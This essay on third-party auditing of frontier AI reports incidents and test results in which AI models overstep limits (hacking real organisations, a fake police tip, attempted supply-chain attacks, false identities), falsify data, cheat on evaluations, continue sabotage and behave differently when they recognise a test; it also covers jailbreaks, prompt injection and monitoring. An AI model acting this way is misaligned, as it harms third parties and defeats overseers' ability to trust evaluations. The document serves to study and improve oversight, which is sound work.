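OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call", and such an admission deserves more trust than a company's praise for itself. It is good evidence that insiders can sense a problem and still be overruled because a metric looks favourable. It also fits the worry about missing expertise, since OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

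The case is much weaker evidence about deadlines or fear, because OpenAI mentions neither. It is also unclear whether outsiders would have done better, since an outside tester using the usual benchmarks could easily have missed the flattery too. Some of the remedy was internal. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the metrics look good.

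### What companies publish and what outsiders can check

A customer deciding whether to trust the agent mostly sees what its maker chooses to publish. The company picks the tests, the model version and the wording, and it can mislead readers without publishing a false number. Suppose the agent obeys 3 percent of planted instructions. In a test of 100 attempts, it has about a 5 percent chance of resisting them all. If the team runs the test ten times, perhaps with slightly different settings, the chance of at least one perfect score is about 39 percent. The team could report that run accurately and leave out the other nine.

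Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Giving outside testers private access does not fully solve the problem, because developers can substantially influence when the testers work, what they cover and what they publish. The contracts that set these terms are rarely public.

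Relying on internal review also hurts careful companies. A company that tested its agent for four months and one that tested for four days can both claim extensive testing. If customers cannot tell them apart, the extra testing brings in little business, and the careful company has less reason to pay for it next time.

### Claude's false tip to the police

Outsiders may also not find out when something goes wrong. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was running a test in which it made up tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Claude filled in the site's form to indicate that it might have information about a case. Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*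 (2026) reported that Claude claimed to remember someone nearby who matched the description.

Anthropic discovered the fake murder tip on September 28, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police on October 7. The website had marked the tip as spam, so the police did not know about it until Anthropic contacted them. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

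Anthropic disclosed the tip on October 9, along with other incidents, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get past limits in one of its tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Stan relayed a New York Times report that Claude had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them. Anthropic judged that the incidents it had found so far had minimal impact.

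More serious incidents had also gone unnoticed for months. In July, Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The exercises were supposed to be offline, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) dates the earliest break-in to April. Anthropic looked for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

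In both cases Anthropic had the relevant records and did not examine them soon enough. Internal reviewers can have full access to the evidence and still not look at it, especially when automated tests produce more text than people can read. But these were failures to monitor tests, so we can infer little from them about how Anthropic's reviewers decide on a release, or whether its staff feel free to object. There is also no sign that the company tried to hide the false tip. It reported an incident that the police had not noticed, although it took nine days to do so after discovering it. An auditor visiting in August might also have missed the tip without searching the same records thoroughly.

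The public's dependence on the company is harder to excuse. If Anthropic had never found the tip, or had said nothing, the police would probably still not know about it. Stan reported that the White House responded to the disclosures by saying AI companies must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models.

### What insiders do better

Much of this criticism has a good reply. Insiders know the system best, can act fastest, and are the only ones who can fix most of what they find. Someone who built the agent's payment screen knows that it malfunctions when a page loads slowly, while an outsider might need a week to discover this. The GPT-4o testers and the Boeing engineer who asked about the sensor both noticed something important before any outsider did.

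Anthropic's July review is an example of how quickly an internal team can act. The company began searching on Thursday, July 23, and stopped all its hacking exercises the same day. By Friday it had found the three break-ins among 141,006 test runs, and on Monday it notified the two organisations it could reach, neither of which had detected the intrusions. An outside team would probably have spent those days negotiating access to the records. It also could not have stopped the exercises, or later switched off internet access for the company's internal tests, as Anthropic did in October.

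But the quick search relied on AI agents and missed a set of records from exercises that also had internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company noticed the gap in August while assembling material for METR, which it had asked to review the incidents. The missing records included a fourth break-in, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to examine, and the search found the same four break-ins and no others as serious. Most outside bodies could not carry out a search nearly this large. But Anthropic was using its own model to look for that model's misconduct, and the model doing the review might share blind spots with the one under review. METR had not found the fourth break-in itself, but preparing evidence for METR had led Anthropic's staff to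 check whether the evidence was complete.

Outside assessment therefore complements internal review but cannot replace it. In the earlier calculation, an outsider working alone would miss 40 percent of serious flaws, nearly twice as many as the three departments with their shared blind spot. When the departments and the outsider all review the system, they would together miss 8.5 percent.

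## What outside auditors test in the model and the product

An outside team with a few weeks and a copy of the computer-operating agent can't test everything, so it has to choose which dangers to look for. Brundage and colleagues propose four categories: intentional misuse, unintended behaviour, failures of information security, and harms that emerge as people use AI, such as emotional dependence. They checked the list against the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered all of them except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those that did little harm. It deliberately leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they no longer practise, which are hard to trace to one company's decisions.

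### Intentional misuse

Testers measure how much a model could help a criminal and, separately, how well its safeguards prevent this. A model that refuses every dangerous request in a test may still have dangerous knowledge that a persistent user could extract.

Capability tests often compare the model with human experts. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, wrote 322 questions about problems in virology experiments. Each question has several statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a warning level of 31 percent, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8 percent. This does not prove that a novice could use Astra to do harm, because answering questions differs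 from working in a laboratory. OpenAI applied its stricter biological safeguards as a precaution.

How testers score refusals can decide the result. Astra scored 63.3 percent on another biology test, below the warning level of 80 percent, but it refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90 percent. Testers can avoid some of this guesswork by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse.

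Hacking tests are easier to score. Testers hide a string of characters in a simulated system, and the model passes if it finds the string by permitted means. Testers still have to decide how to count repeated attempts. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra ten long hacking challenges. Astra solved nine at least once, but its average success rate was 59 percent. The nine-out-of-ten figure matters more if a criminal can keep trying.

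Safeguard tests need to measure both how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it allows harmless ones, because a model could score perfectly on the first measure by refusing everything. SecureBio found that Astra, with its safeguards on, refused 82.9 percent of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed only 95.3 percent of harmless requests, down from 99 percent. An auditor would worry most about a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that works on many forbidden requests, because criminals could share it.

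### Unintended behaviour

An agent can also do damage when its user makes a reasonable request. To test for this, auditors can build a realistic simulated office, with email, a browser and a sales system, and give the agent ordinary tasks with vague instructions. They then count how often it buys something without permission, deletes the wrong file or sends private data to a stranger.

OpenAI ran tests like these on its own models. GPT-5.6 Sol caused some unintended harm in 18.8 percent of them and Astra in 3.4 percent. When the models received a policy explaining when to ask the user for approval, as they do by default in the product, the rates fell to 8.0 and 3.0 percent. An auditor who tested only without the policy would have greatly overstated the risk of the product with GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model. The tests were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't estimate how often such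 harm occurs in normal use.

The failure rate that should cause concern depends on the harm. A clumsy email once in a thousand sessions may be tolerable, but permanently deleting a folder that often probably isn't. OpenAI therefore also scored severity when it simulated 54,218 past coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Auditors can also count unequal error rates between groups of people as unintended behaviour, and audits of hiring software focus on these.

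### Information security

Much of this category concerns the company's own defences, such as limits on who can copy the model, which an auditor has to examine from inside the company. But auditors can attack the product with planted instructions and count how often the agent obeys them.

Gray Swan, which builds automated tools for attacking AI systems, tried 1,810 attacks on Astra in coding, tool-use and computer-use tasks. The attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5 percent with 15 attempts per scenario, down from 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of hidden instructions.

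These two results are closer than they look. They come from different attacks, and Gray Swan counted success within 15 attempts, while OpenAI averaged over single attempts. If attempts are independent and each has a 0.21 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 3 percent in 15 attempts and about 65 percent in 500. Someone who plants an instruction on a popular website may get thousands of attempts. A resistance rate is therefore of little use to a customer who doesn't know how many attempts it allowed.

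### Harms that emerge from use

Some harms can develop gradually even if no single answer looks dangerous. For example, a lonely user might talk to an AI every night and slowly stop calling friends. To look for such problems, testers can have another model play a distressed user in a long conversation, then check each reply against the developer's policy. OpenAI tests how its models handle mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm this way, and reports the share of replies that comply.

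Even when a high share of replies are good, many conversations can contain a bad one. If 99 percent of replies comply and failures are independent, a conversation with 100 replies has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one bad reply. The auditor would need to know how bad that reply was and whether it came when the user was most vulnerable.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found in April 2026 that the way people phrase their messages affects how much a model flatters them. Testers who use only one phrasing could easily get an unrepresentative result.

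A bigger limitation is that simulated users cannot become dependent. To measure dependence, researchers would have to follow real people for weeks or months, which is hard before a launch. This may partly explain why there is little outside testing for it. The outside tests in Astra's system card cover biology, hacking, deception, hijacking and the monitoring of the model's reasoning, but not emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues found that company policies only partly covered these harms, and that the California and New York laws they examined did not cover them at all.

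### One engagement from start to finish

Suppose the hospital will buy the computer-operating agent only if an outside auditor confirms its maker's claim that it is "safe with payments". That phrase is too vague to test, so the two sides agree on a more precise claim, that the agent pays without the customer's approval in fewer than one session in a thousand, even when a web page tells it to. The one-in-a-thousand limit also determines how much testing the auditor must do. An agent that fails in one session in a thousand on average has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 sessions without a failure, so the auditor needs about that many failure-free sessions to support the claim with 95 percent confidence.

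They then choose which versions to test. The auditor asks for a helpful-only version, to learn what the agent can do, and for the complete product with every filter and confirmation screen, to learn what customers will experience. The auditor records each version's exact model and settings so that someone can later compare them with what the company releases.

Capability tests come early because they show how much depends on the safeguards. The auditor gives the helpful-only version some fraud tasks on a sealed copy of a bank's website. A gap in the safeguards is less alarming if the agent fails every task despite plenty of time and good tools, but the safeguards have to be very good if it completes most of them.

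Red-teamers then attack the safeguards. Four private organisations did this for Astra, using an interface that showed which layer had blocked a request. OpenAI judged how serious an attack was first by how much forbidden help it unlocked, and then by how much of the model's ability survived, because an attack can get past a filter but leave the model less capable. None of the four organisations found an attack that met the company's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new ways to get help with hacking, which the company then addressed. Those searches had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, so the outside teams' failure to find a serious attack is weaker evidence than it first appears.

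The auditor also tests how the agent behaves when nobody is attacking it but honesty is inconvenient. For example, the auditor can make a payment fail and see whether the agent reports the failure or tells the customer that everything went well. If the company shares the agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works, the auditor can look there for signs that the agent had detected the failure.

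Suppose the auditor finds that the agent pays without asking whenever a page reloads during the confirmation step. The auditor reports the fault to the company immediately and includes a full record of the session so engineers can reproduce it. After the fix, the auditor repeats the original test and tries slower pages, duplicate tabs and other variations, in case the engineers fixed only the example they received. The auditor also checks that ordinary payments still work. The final report should include the original failure and the retest, because the hospital may want to know that the first version failed.

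Some faults appear only after launch and need the same treatment. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on June 9, 2026, and three days later the US government restricted it because of a jailbreak that exposed its hacking abilities. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the model returned worldwide on July 1, after the flaw was addressed.

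### Checking the developer's work or testing its conclusion

The hospital's auditor designed new tests. An outside auditor can instead check whether the company ran its own tests properly, which may take less time. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, calls this check "confirmation". It calls testing the company's conclusion by other methods "robustness".

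An assessor can check a company's work by rerunning its tests. If the company found that the agent obeys 3 percent of planted instructions and the assessor finds 9 percent, someone has to explain the difference. The assessor can also review the method, and might notice that every planted instruction was in English. Or the assessor can review the whole argument, from the evidence to the decision, and might object that a 3 percent failure rate is too high to justify a general launch. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models seems to be this last kind. Brundage and colleagues consider it one of the first audits to reach AAL-1, the lowest of their assurance levels.

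To test robustness, assessors choose their own methods or attack the system as a criminal would. This can reveal dangers the company never thought to test for. But the results depend heavily on the assessors' skill, and good assessors are scarce. Someone who reads the company's documents may also spot a bad inference that an attacker would miss.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a danger threshold, while models near or above one might benefit from both. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but the company's own tests usually establish how far a model is from the threshold, so an error in those tests could also lead the company to choose the weaker check. The forum's members would undergo these assessments themselves, so they have an interest in keeping them limited.

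Outside experts sometimes do neither job and instead help the company build better tests. The forum calls this "supplementation". SecureBio's virology questions, for example, improved OpenAI's testing, but the assessment was still first-party.

### What outside testers found in 2025 and 2026

AISI has spent much of this period testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe the method, in which a model works as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company. They tested three Anthropic models and OpenAI's GPT-5, but could read the full chain of thought only for the Anthropic models.

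By April 2026 the institute had 297 scenarios. It used them on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 before release, and on two older models. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported no case in which a model began sabotage unprompted. AISI also gave the models records of sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent, and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued sabotage after earlier reasoning about it, it presented its work as harmless 65 percent of the time.

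Earlier models had often refused to help with safety research, and the two newest almost never did. This improvement followed AISI's earlier testing, but the timing alone does not prove that the tests caused it.

AISI made a more alarming discovery by accident while running a hacking exercise on July 28, 2026. The models had internet access, and the developers' filters were off so that AISI could see what the models could do at full strength. AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reported that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Most of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and some from GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack by trying to slip harmful code into software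 that other people rely on. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

Anthropic paused some outside hacking tests and tightened its containment and monitoring, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. In the company's later simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, down from roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. But AISI, which had found the problem, could not check this improvement before the release because Anthropic had not given it the model.

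AISI then built a new test based on recent supply-chain attacks and used it on GPT-6 Astra. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which the internet seemed to be open by mistake, while other AI models simulated everything that Astra touched. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. In some of these attacks, it invented false identities or made useful contributions to a software project to win its developers' trust. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the figure fell to 2 in 500. Astra often asked for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply.

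OpenAI's own tests had produced much better results. In one, the company gave models very hard hacking problems with a forbidden shortcut available. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did. Yet AISI found that Astra attempted supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true because a model can become less likely to misbehave in one way and more likely to in another. An assessor who had only rerun OpenAI's test would probably have missed the increase in supply-chain attacks.

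Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its chain of thought for two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human when asked follow-up questions. It never falsified data in 20,000 further runs where the instructions explained the harm false data would cause.

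OpenAI published the AISI and Apollo findings in the system card when it released Astra on September 3. It also launched a monitor that can pause or end a user's session after signs of serious misbehaviour, though it attributed the monitor to its experience using Astra internally.

OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's models in 2025, which Brundage and colleagues consider promising. Few organisations know as much as these two about testing frontier models, but each had a commercial interest in how its rival performed. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

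### Why a clean result may mislead

An auditor who finds nothing wrong may not have tried hard enough. AISI has shown that letting an agent use more computing power during a test changes what it appears able to do. In hacking tests of Astra, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts let Astra use up to 64 helper agents, and it broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. Astra then needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the browser's official release. The two results do not contradict each other, because the targets were different.

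Models may also have seen the test questions, or similar ones, during training. On capability tests, this usually makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra got a perfect score on one hacking benchmark, but OpenAI suspected that the model had memorised some of the published flaws, so it built a second test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. The error is more worrying on behaviour tests, because a model that has learned the right response to one familiar scenario may look safe and still fail in others. OpenAI therefore wrote several of Astra's behaviour tests after training had finished.

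A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether the model was well aligned. AISI made its simulated workplace more realistic until models could not reliably tell ordinary tasks there from real use, but they could still recognise alignment tests from the tasks themselves.

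Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse. AISI's result would be less worrying if Astra attacked outside targets only when it correctly believed they were simulated. But models can be wrong about this, and in earlier incidents some described real systems as simulated before attacking them. After the July accident, AISI's researchers did not know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

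A model that cheats successfully on a test looks more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests, for instance by searching the internet for solutions. Asking the models about it afterwards was unreliable, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Cheating also significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Auditors can catch much of it by reading the records of each run, but a three-day engagement leaves little time for that.

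Finally, the auditor may have tested something other than what customers receive. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra, and SecureBio ran its capability tests with the production filters off. Both choices were sensible for the auditors' questions, but neither version was exactly the released product. Even when the model stays the same, a company can change its instructions, filters, memory or tools after the audit, which Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift". For example, if the maker of the computer-operating agent connects it to banking software a week after the payment audit, the hospital can no longer rely on those 3,000 clean sessions.

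## What outside auditors examine in the company

The hospital's 3,000 clean sessions are evidence about one version of one product. The company that makes the agent may also be running an unreleased successor on its own servers, a cheaper version for small businesses, and a version for a bank that asked for fewer confirmation screens. An auditor can be right about the agent and still give people the wrong idea of the company's risks. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", which means judging the whole company by one part of it or by a simplified picture of it.

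### Four abstraction errors

An auditor may look only at a company's best-behaved system, an error Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". AI companies have many systems at once, including previews for partners, versions retrained for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor could easily have made a similar error at Anthropic, which runs filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on the company's human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. An auditor who tested only the public product that winter might have correctly reported that its filters worked, but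 missed the platforms where they were off.

Configuration drift is another of the four. If the agent's maker connected the agent to banking software, the hospital's payment audit would be out of date. A less visible change, such as sending some requests to a smaller model at busy times, could also make the audit out of date.

Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. Suppose the agent has a browsing tool that can read any web page but cannot send anything, and an email tool that can send messages but reads only the customer's own notes. Each tool passes its test. But if the browsing tool saves a page to the notes and that page contains a hidden instruction, the email tool can read the instruction and forward the customer's bank statements. Conversely, strong controls may keep the risk low even when a model has worrying abilities.

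The last error is to infer that a company is secure because its product is. The agent's public interface might have strong passwords, usage limits and good fraud detection, while dozens of employees can copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the product's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen, and they suspect many more cases are not public.

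More testing of the same product would not reveal most of these problems. But an audit of the whole company costs more and takes longer, and Brundage and colleagues admit it is hard to do. A narrow audit may suit a hospital better if it only wants to know whether the agent will pay bills safely, as long as nobody presents the result as a judgement on the company.

### Models, hardware and governance

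Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to examine models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. For models and systems, the auditor would start with a list of everything the company runs, including models still in training, and then decide which to test.

Hardware records help the auditor check whether the company's list of trained models is complete. A company with 100,000 AI chips has 9 million chip-days available in a 90-day quarter. If its records show 4.6 million for training, 3.1 million for serving customers and 0.7 million for experiments and repairs, 600,000 chip-days are unaccounted for, enough to run 10,000 chips for 60 days. The chips may have sat idle, the bookkeeping may be poor, which would also be worth knowing, or the company may have trained a model it did not mention. This accounting is technically difficult, and auditors in shorter engagements will probably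 have to rely on what the company tells them.

Governance covers who makes decisions, what they know at the time, and what happens when something goes wrong. Each source of evidence has its own weakness, so auditors compare several.

| What the auditor inspects | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Release checklists | Which checks the company requires before a launch | Staff may fill them in afterwards |
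| Decision records | Who approved the agent, on what evidence and over whose objections | People may argue on a call and write down only the outcome |
| Incident logs | Whether the same fault keeps returning, and how quickly staff respond | A short log may mean few incidents or poor detection |
| Staff interviews | Which rules people follow and which they skip | Employees may fear the consequences of speaking |
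| Reporting channels | Whether a worried employee can reach the board without going through a manager | An empty inbox may mean that nobody trusts the channel |
| Security controls | Who can copy the weights, and whether anyone would notice | A written rule may have no software enforcing it |

Governance evidence also helps auditors decide how far to trust the rest of the evidence. For example, they should read a safety report more closely if its author's bonus depends on the launch.

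### Testing one claim about releases

Suppose the company claims that it releases no model without safety sign-off. The auditor first has to establish what the claim means. "Release" might or might not include giving a model to employees or to one partner. The company also has to say who can sign off, and whether new instructions for an old model need a new sign-off.

Next, the auditor needs a list of releases. It is better to build this list from the servers' logs than to get it from the safety team, whose list would leave out any release that bypassed the team. Software can then compare the list with the sign-offs, checking whether each release has a sign-off, whether the sign-off came before the release, and whether it names the same version.

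A sign-off may be hollow, for example because the person who signed never opened the test results. Checking for this takes hours per release, so the auditor takes a sample. If six of the 120 sign-offs are hollow, a random sample of 30 has about a 17 percent chance of missing all six, and a sample of 60 has about a 1.4 percent chance. The auditor might add a few releases that look risky, such as urgent fixes and launches late on a Friday.

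For each sampled release, the auditor reads the checklist, the test results and the messages around the decision, then separately interviews the person who signed and the engineer who launched the model. For example, the record might show that the head of safety approved version 4.2 at 16:05, but she remembers approving a trial for 500 customers, while the engineer remembers releasing it to everyone. Both are telling the truth and the record is accurate, but she never approved the full release, and the auditor would not have learned this from the records alone.

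The auditor can also ask an engineer to try releasing a model without a sign-off on a test system. If the software blocks the release, the company depends less on people remembering the rule.

Employees may stay silent in interviews for the same reasons as internal reviewers. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, add that employees may doubt that anything will change or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. Private interviews help, as does a clear statement from management of what staff may tell the auditor. Letting the auditor choose whom to interview probably helps too.

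Even with a perfect result, the auditor would have shown only that someone with authority approved each release beforehand, not that the approvals were wise.

### Compliance reviews and adequacy

In a compliance review, an independent outsider assesses whether a company follows its own safety framework. When Homewood and colleagues wrote in May 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, and two of them, Anthropic and the Emirati technology company G42, had committed to commissioning such reviews.

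Many promises in the framework are too vague for a reviewer to grade as kept or broken, so Homewood and colleagues suggest translating them into controls, which are specific practices that someone can check. In their example, the objective is to keep a safety case (the structured argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after the model's release. The controls might include naming two people to monitor it, reviewing possible threats every quarter, and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random set of controls for each objective and reports any deviations. However, a company can end up maintaining a rigid list of controls while new risks appear.

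Some commitments are worded so loosely that a company cannot break them. Anthropic's framework, for example, stated at the time that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on its safety assessments, so it would comply even if it consulted no experts. Homewood and colleagues propose that companies specify the conditions that trigger a consultation, so that a reviewer could check whether they complied.

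The result also depends on what the reviewer sees. Organisation charts and board minutes show how a company intends to govern itself. Internal reports and approval emails show whether the procedures exist, and interviews and observation show whether people follow them. System logs and tests let the reviewer check without relying on anyone's account. In the "minimalist" version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm looks only at sources such as charts and minutes, and the company publicly acknowledges that a review took place, from which a customer would learn almost nothing about compliance.

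In the more ambitious external reviews, a large accounting firm works with an AI evaluation firm or other specialists. Accountants know how to check compliance but know little about frontier AI, while evaluators such as METR know frontier AI but know little about checking compliance. One co-author works for METR, which could gain work from this arrangement, but the division of skills seems right. The evidence that such reviews improve compliance comes from other fields, where researchers have found, for instance, that employees perform better when they expect an audit.

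A company can comply fully with a bad framework. If the agent's maker promises to try ten planted instructions before each launch and always does, it passes its compliance review, but ten attempts are far too few to reliably find a fault that appears three times in a hundred. In an adequacy review, auditors assess whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are good enough for the risks.

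Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) carried out one part of an outside review when they scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. All six researchers work for SaferAI, so the choice and weighting of the criteria reflect one organisation's view of good practice. A company could also write an excellent framework and ignore it, so customers need to know both whether the framework is good and whether the company follows it.

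### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

Companies can also seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its work with AI. Outside certification bodies issue the certificates, not ISO. They check, among other things, that the organisation has defined what its management system covers, assesses risks and effects on people, assigns responsibilities, audits itself, and corrects what goes wrong. Certificates usually last three years, with shorter visits in between.

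The certificate applies to the management system and does not mean that any particular model is safe. Suppose the agent's maker finds that its product obeys three of every hundred planted instructions. The company could still satisfy the standard if it records the risk, names someone responsible, compares the figure with its own criteria and accepts it. A rival with a much safer agent but no written records would fail. The organisation also chooses the scope, so a reader should check whether the certificate covers the team that trains the models or only the one that sells them.

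Certification is still useful to the hospital, because a supplier with a working management system is more likely to notice a fault and to have someone whose job is to fix it. But the hospital may see little of the evidence. Homewood and colleagues note that with older certificates for information security, technology companies advertise the certificate but share the audit report only under a confidentiality agreement.

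### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

The best-documented outside review of a frontier company's safety reasoning began on August 20, 2025, when Anthropic gave METR a draft report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already in use. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the models' own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

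The argument covered nine routes to disaster, such as a model quietly weakening safety research, poisoning the training data of its successors, or copying itself outside the company. It rested on three claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

METR received Anthropic's unredacted sabotage risk report, a review by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 was below a danger threshold for autonomy. It could also question staff in writing and on calls. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also describes an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR asked the company to confirm. One was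 that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. Another was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its chain of thought, because a model trained that way might learn to leave such thoughts out.

The checklist led to the most useful discovery in the review. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest; Anthropic had the facts but had not examined them closely until METR asked.

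METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers against what employees believed. It asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal chat and let METR contact others privately. By publication, METR had conducted only one interview, a very weak test, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, and that each of the nine routes contributed little to it. It mostly agreed that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning and had no stable dangerous goals. Its final review still listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, compared with six and seventeen in an earlier draft. Two of the significant issues were that a model might learn to pursue a bad goal without ever writing about it, and that it might also recognise tests without writing about them, which would weaken the test results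 Anthropic relied on. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be to sabotage safety research or poison training data. METR thought existing models might conceivably manage it if the company took no precautions.

The public version of Anthropic's report left out technical details about how the company filters data, trains its models and conducts research, and how one generation of models differs from the next. Anthropic cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of misuse. METR read the missing passages and judged the redactions reasonable. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic described some of the withheld evidence in general terms. The answers to the checklist remain private. METR could not verify some of what Anthropic told it, including estimates of the computing power that went into each model.

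### Later METR reviews in 2026

METR reviewed Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February and March 2026. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but had more reservations. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR said it was "uncertain" about one of the four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR had seen the model cheat in more than 10 percent of runs on one set of long programming tasks.

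METR also objected that Anthropic had judged the limits of the model's abilities mainly by surveying 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But three had at first called this likely and two had thought it already possible. They changed their answers after the company followed up with them.

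METR returned to the survey in a May review of the risk that AI could automate scientific research. It found that one of the five respondents had never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic counted that person as a "no". The lowest available answer was a chance below 50 percent, so a "no" could mean anything from impossible to nearly even odds. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepts the conclusion that the risk was very low but calls the evidence for it inadequate. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported such automation.

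Saying only that METR agreed with Anthropic would leave out most of this. Also, in both 2026 reviews, METR based some of its confidence on the model's record after release, which nobody has when deciding whether to release a model.

Anthropic could veto publication of both reviews, although METR reported only one small rewording to protect confidential information. In April 2026, Anthropic allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. The Trust had not requested one for the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

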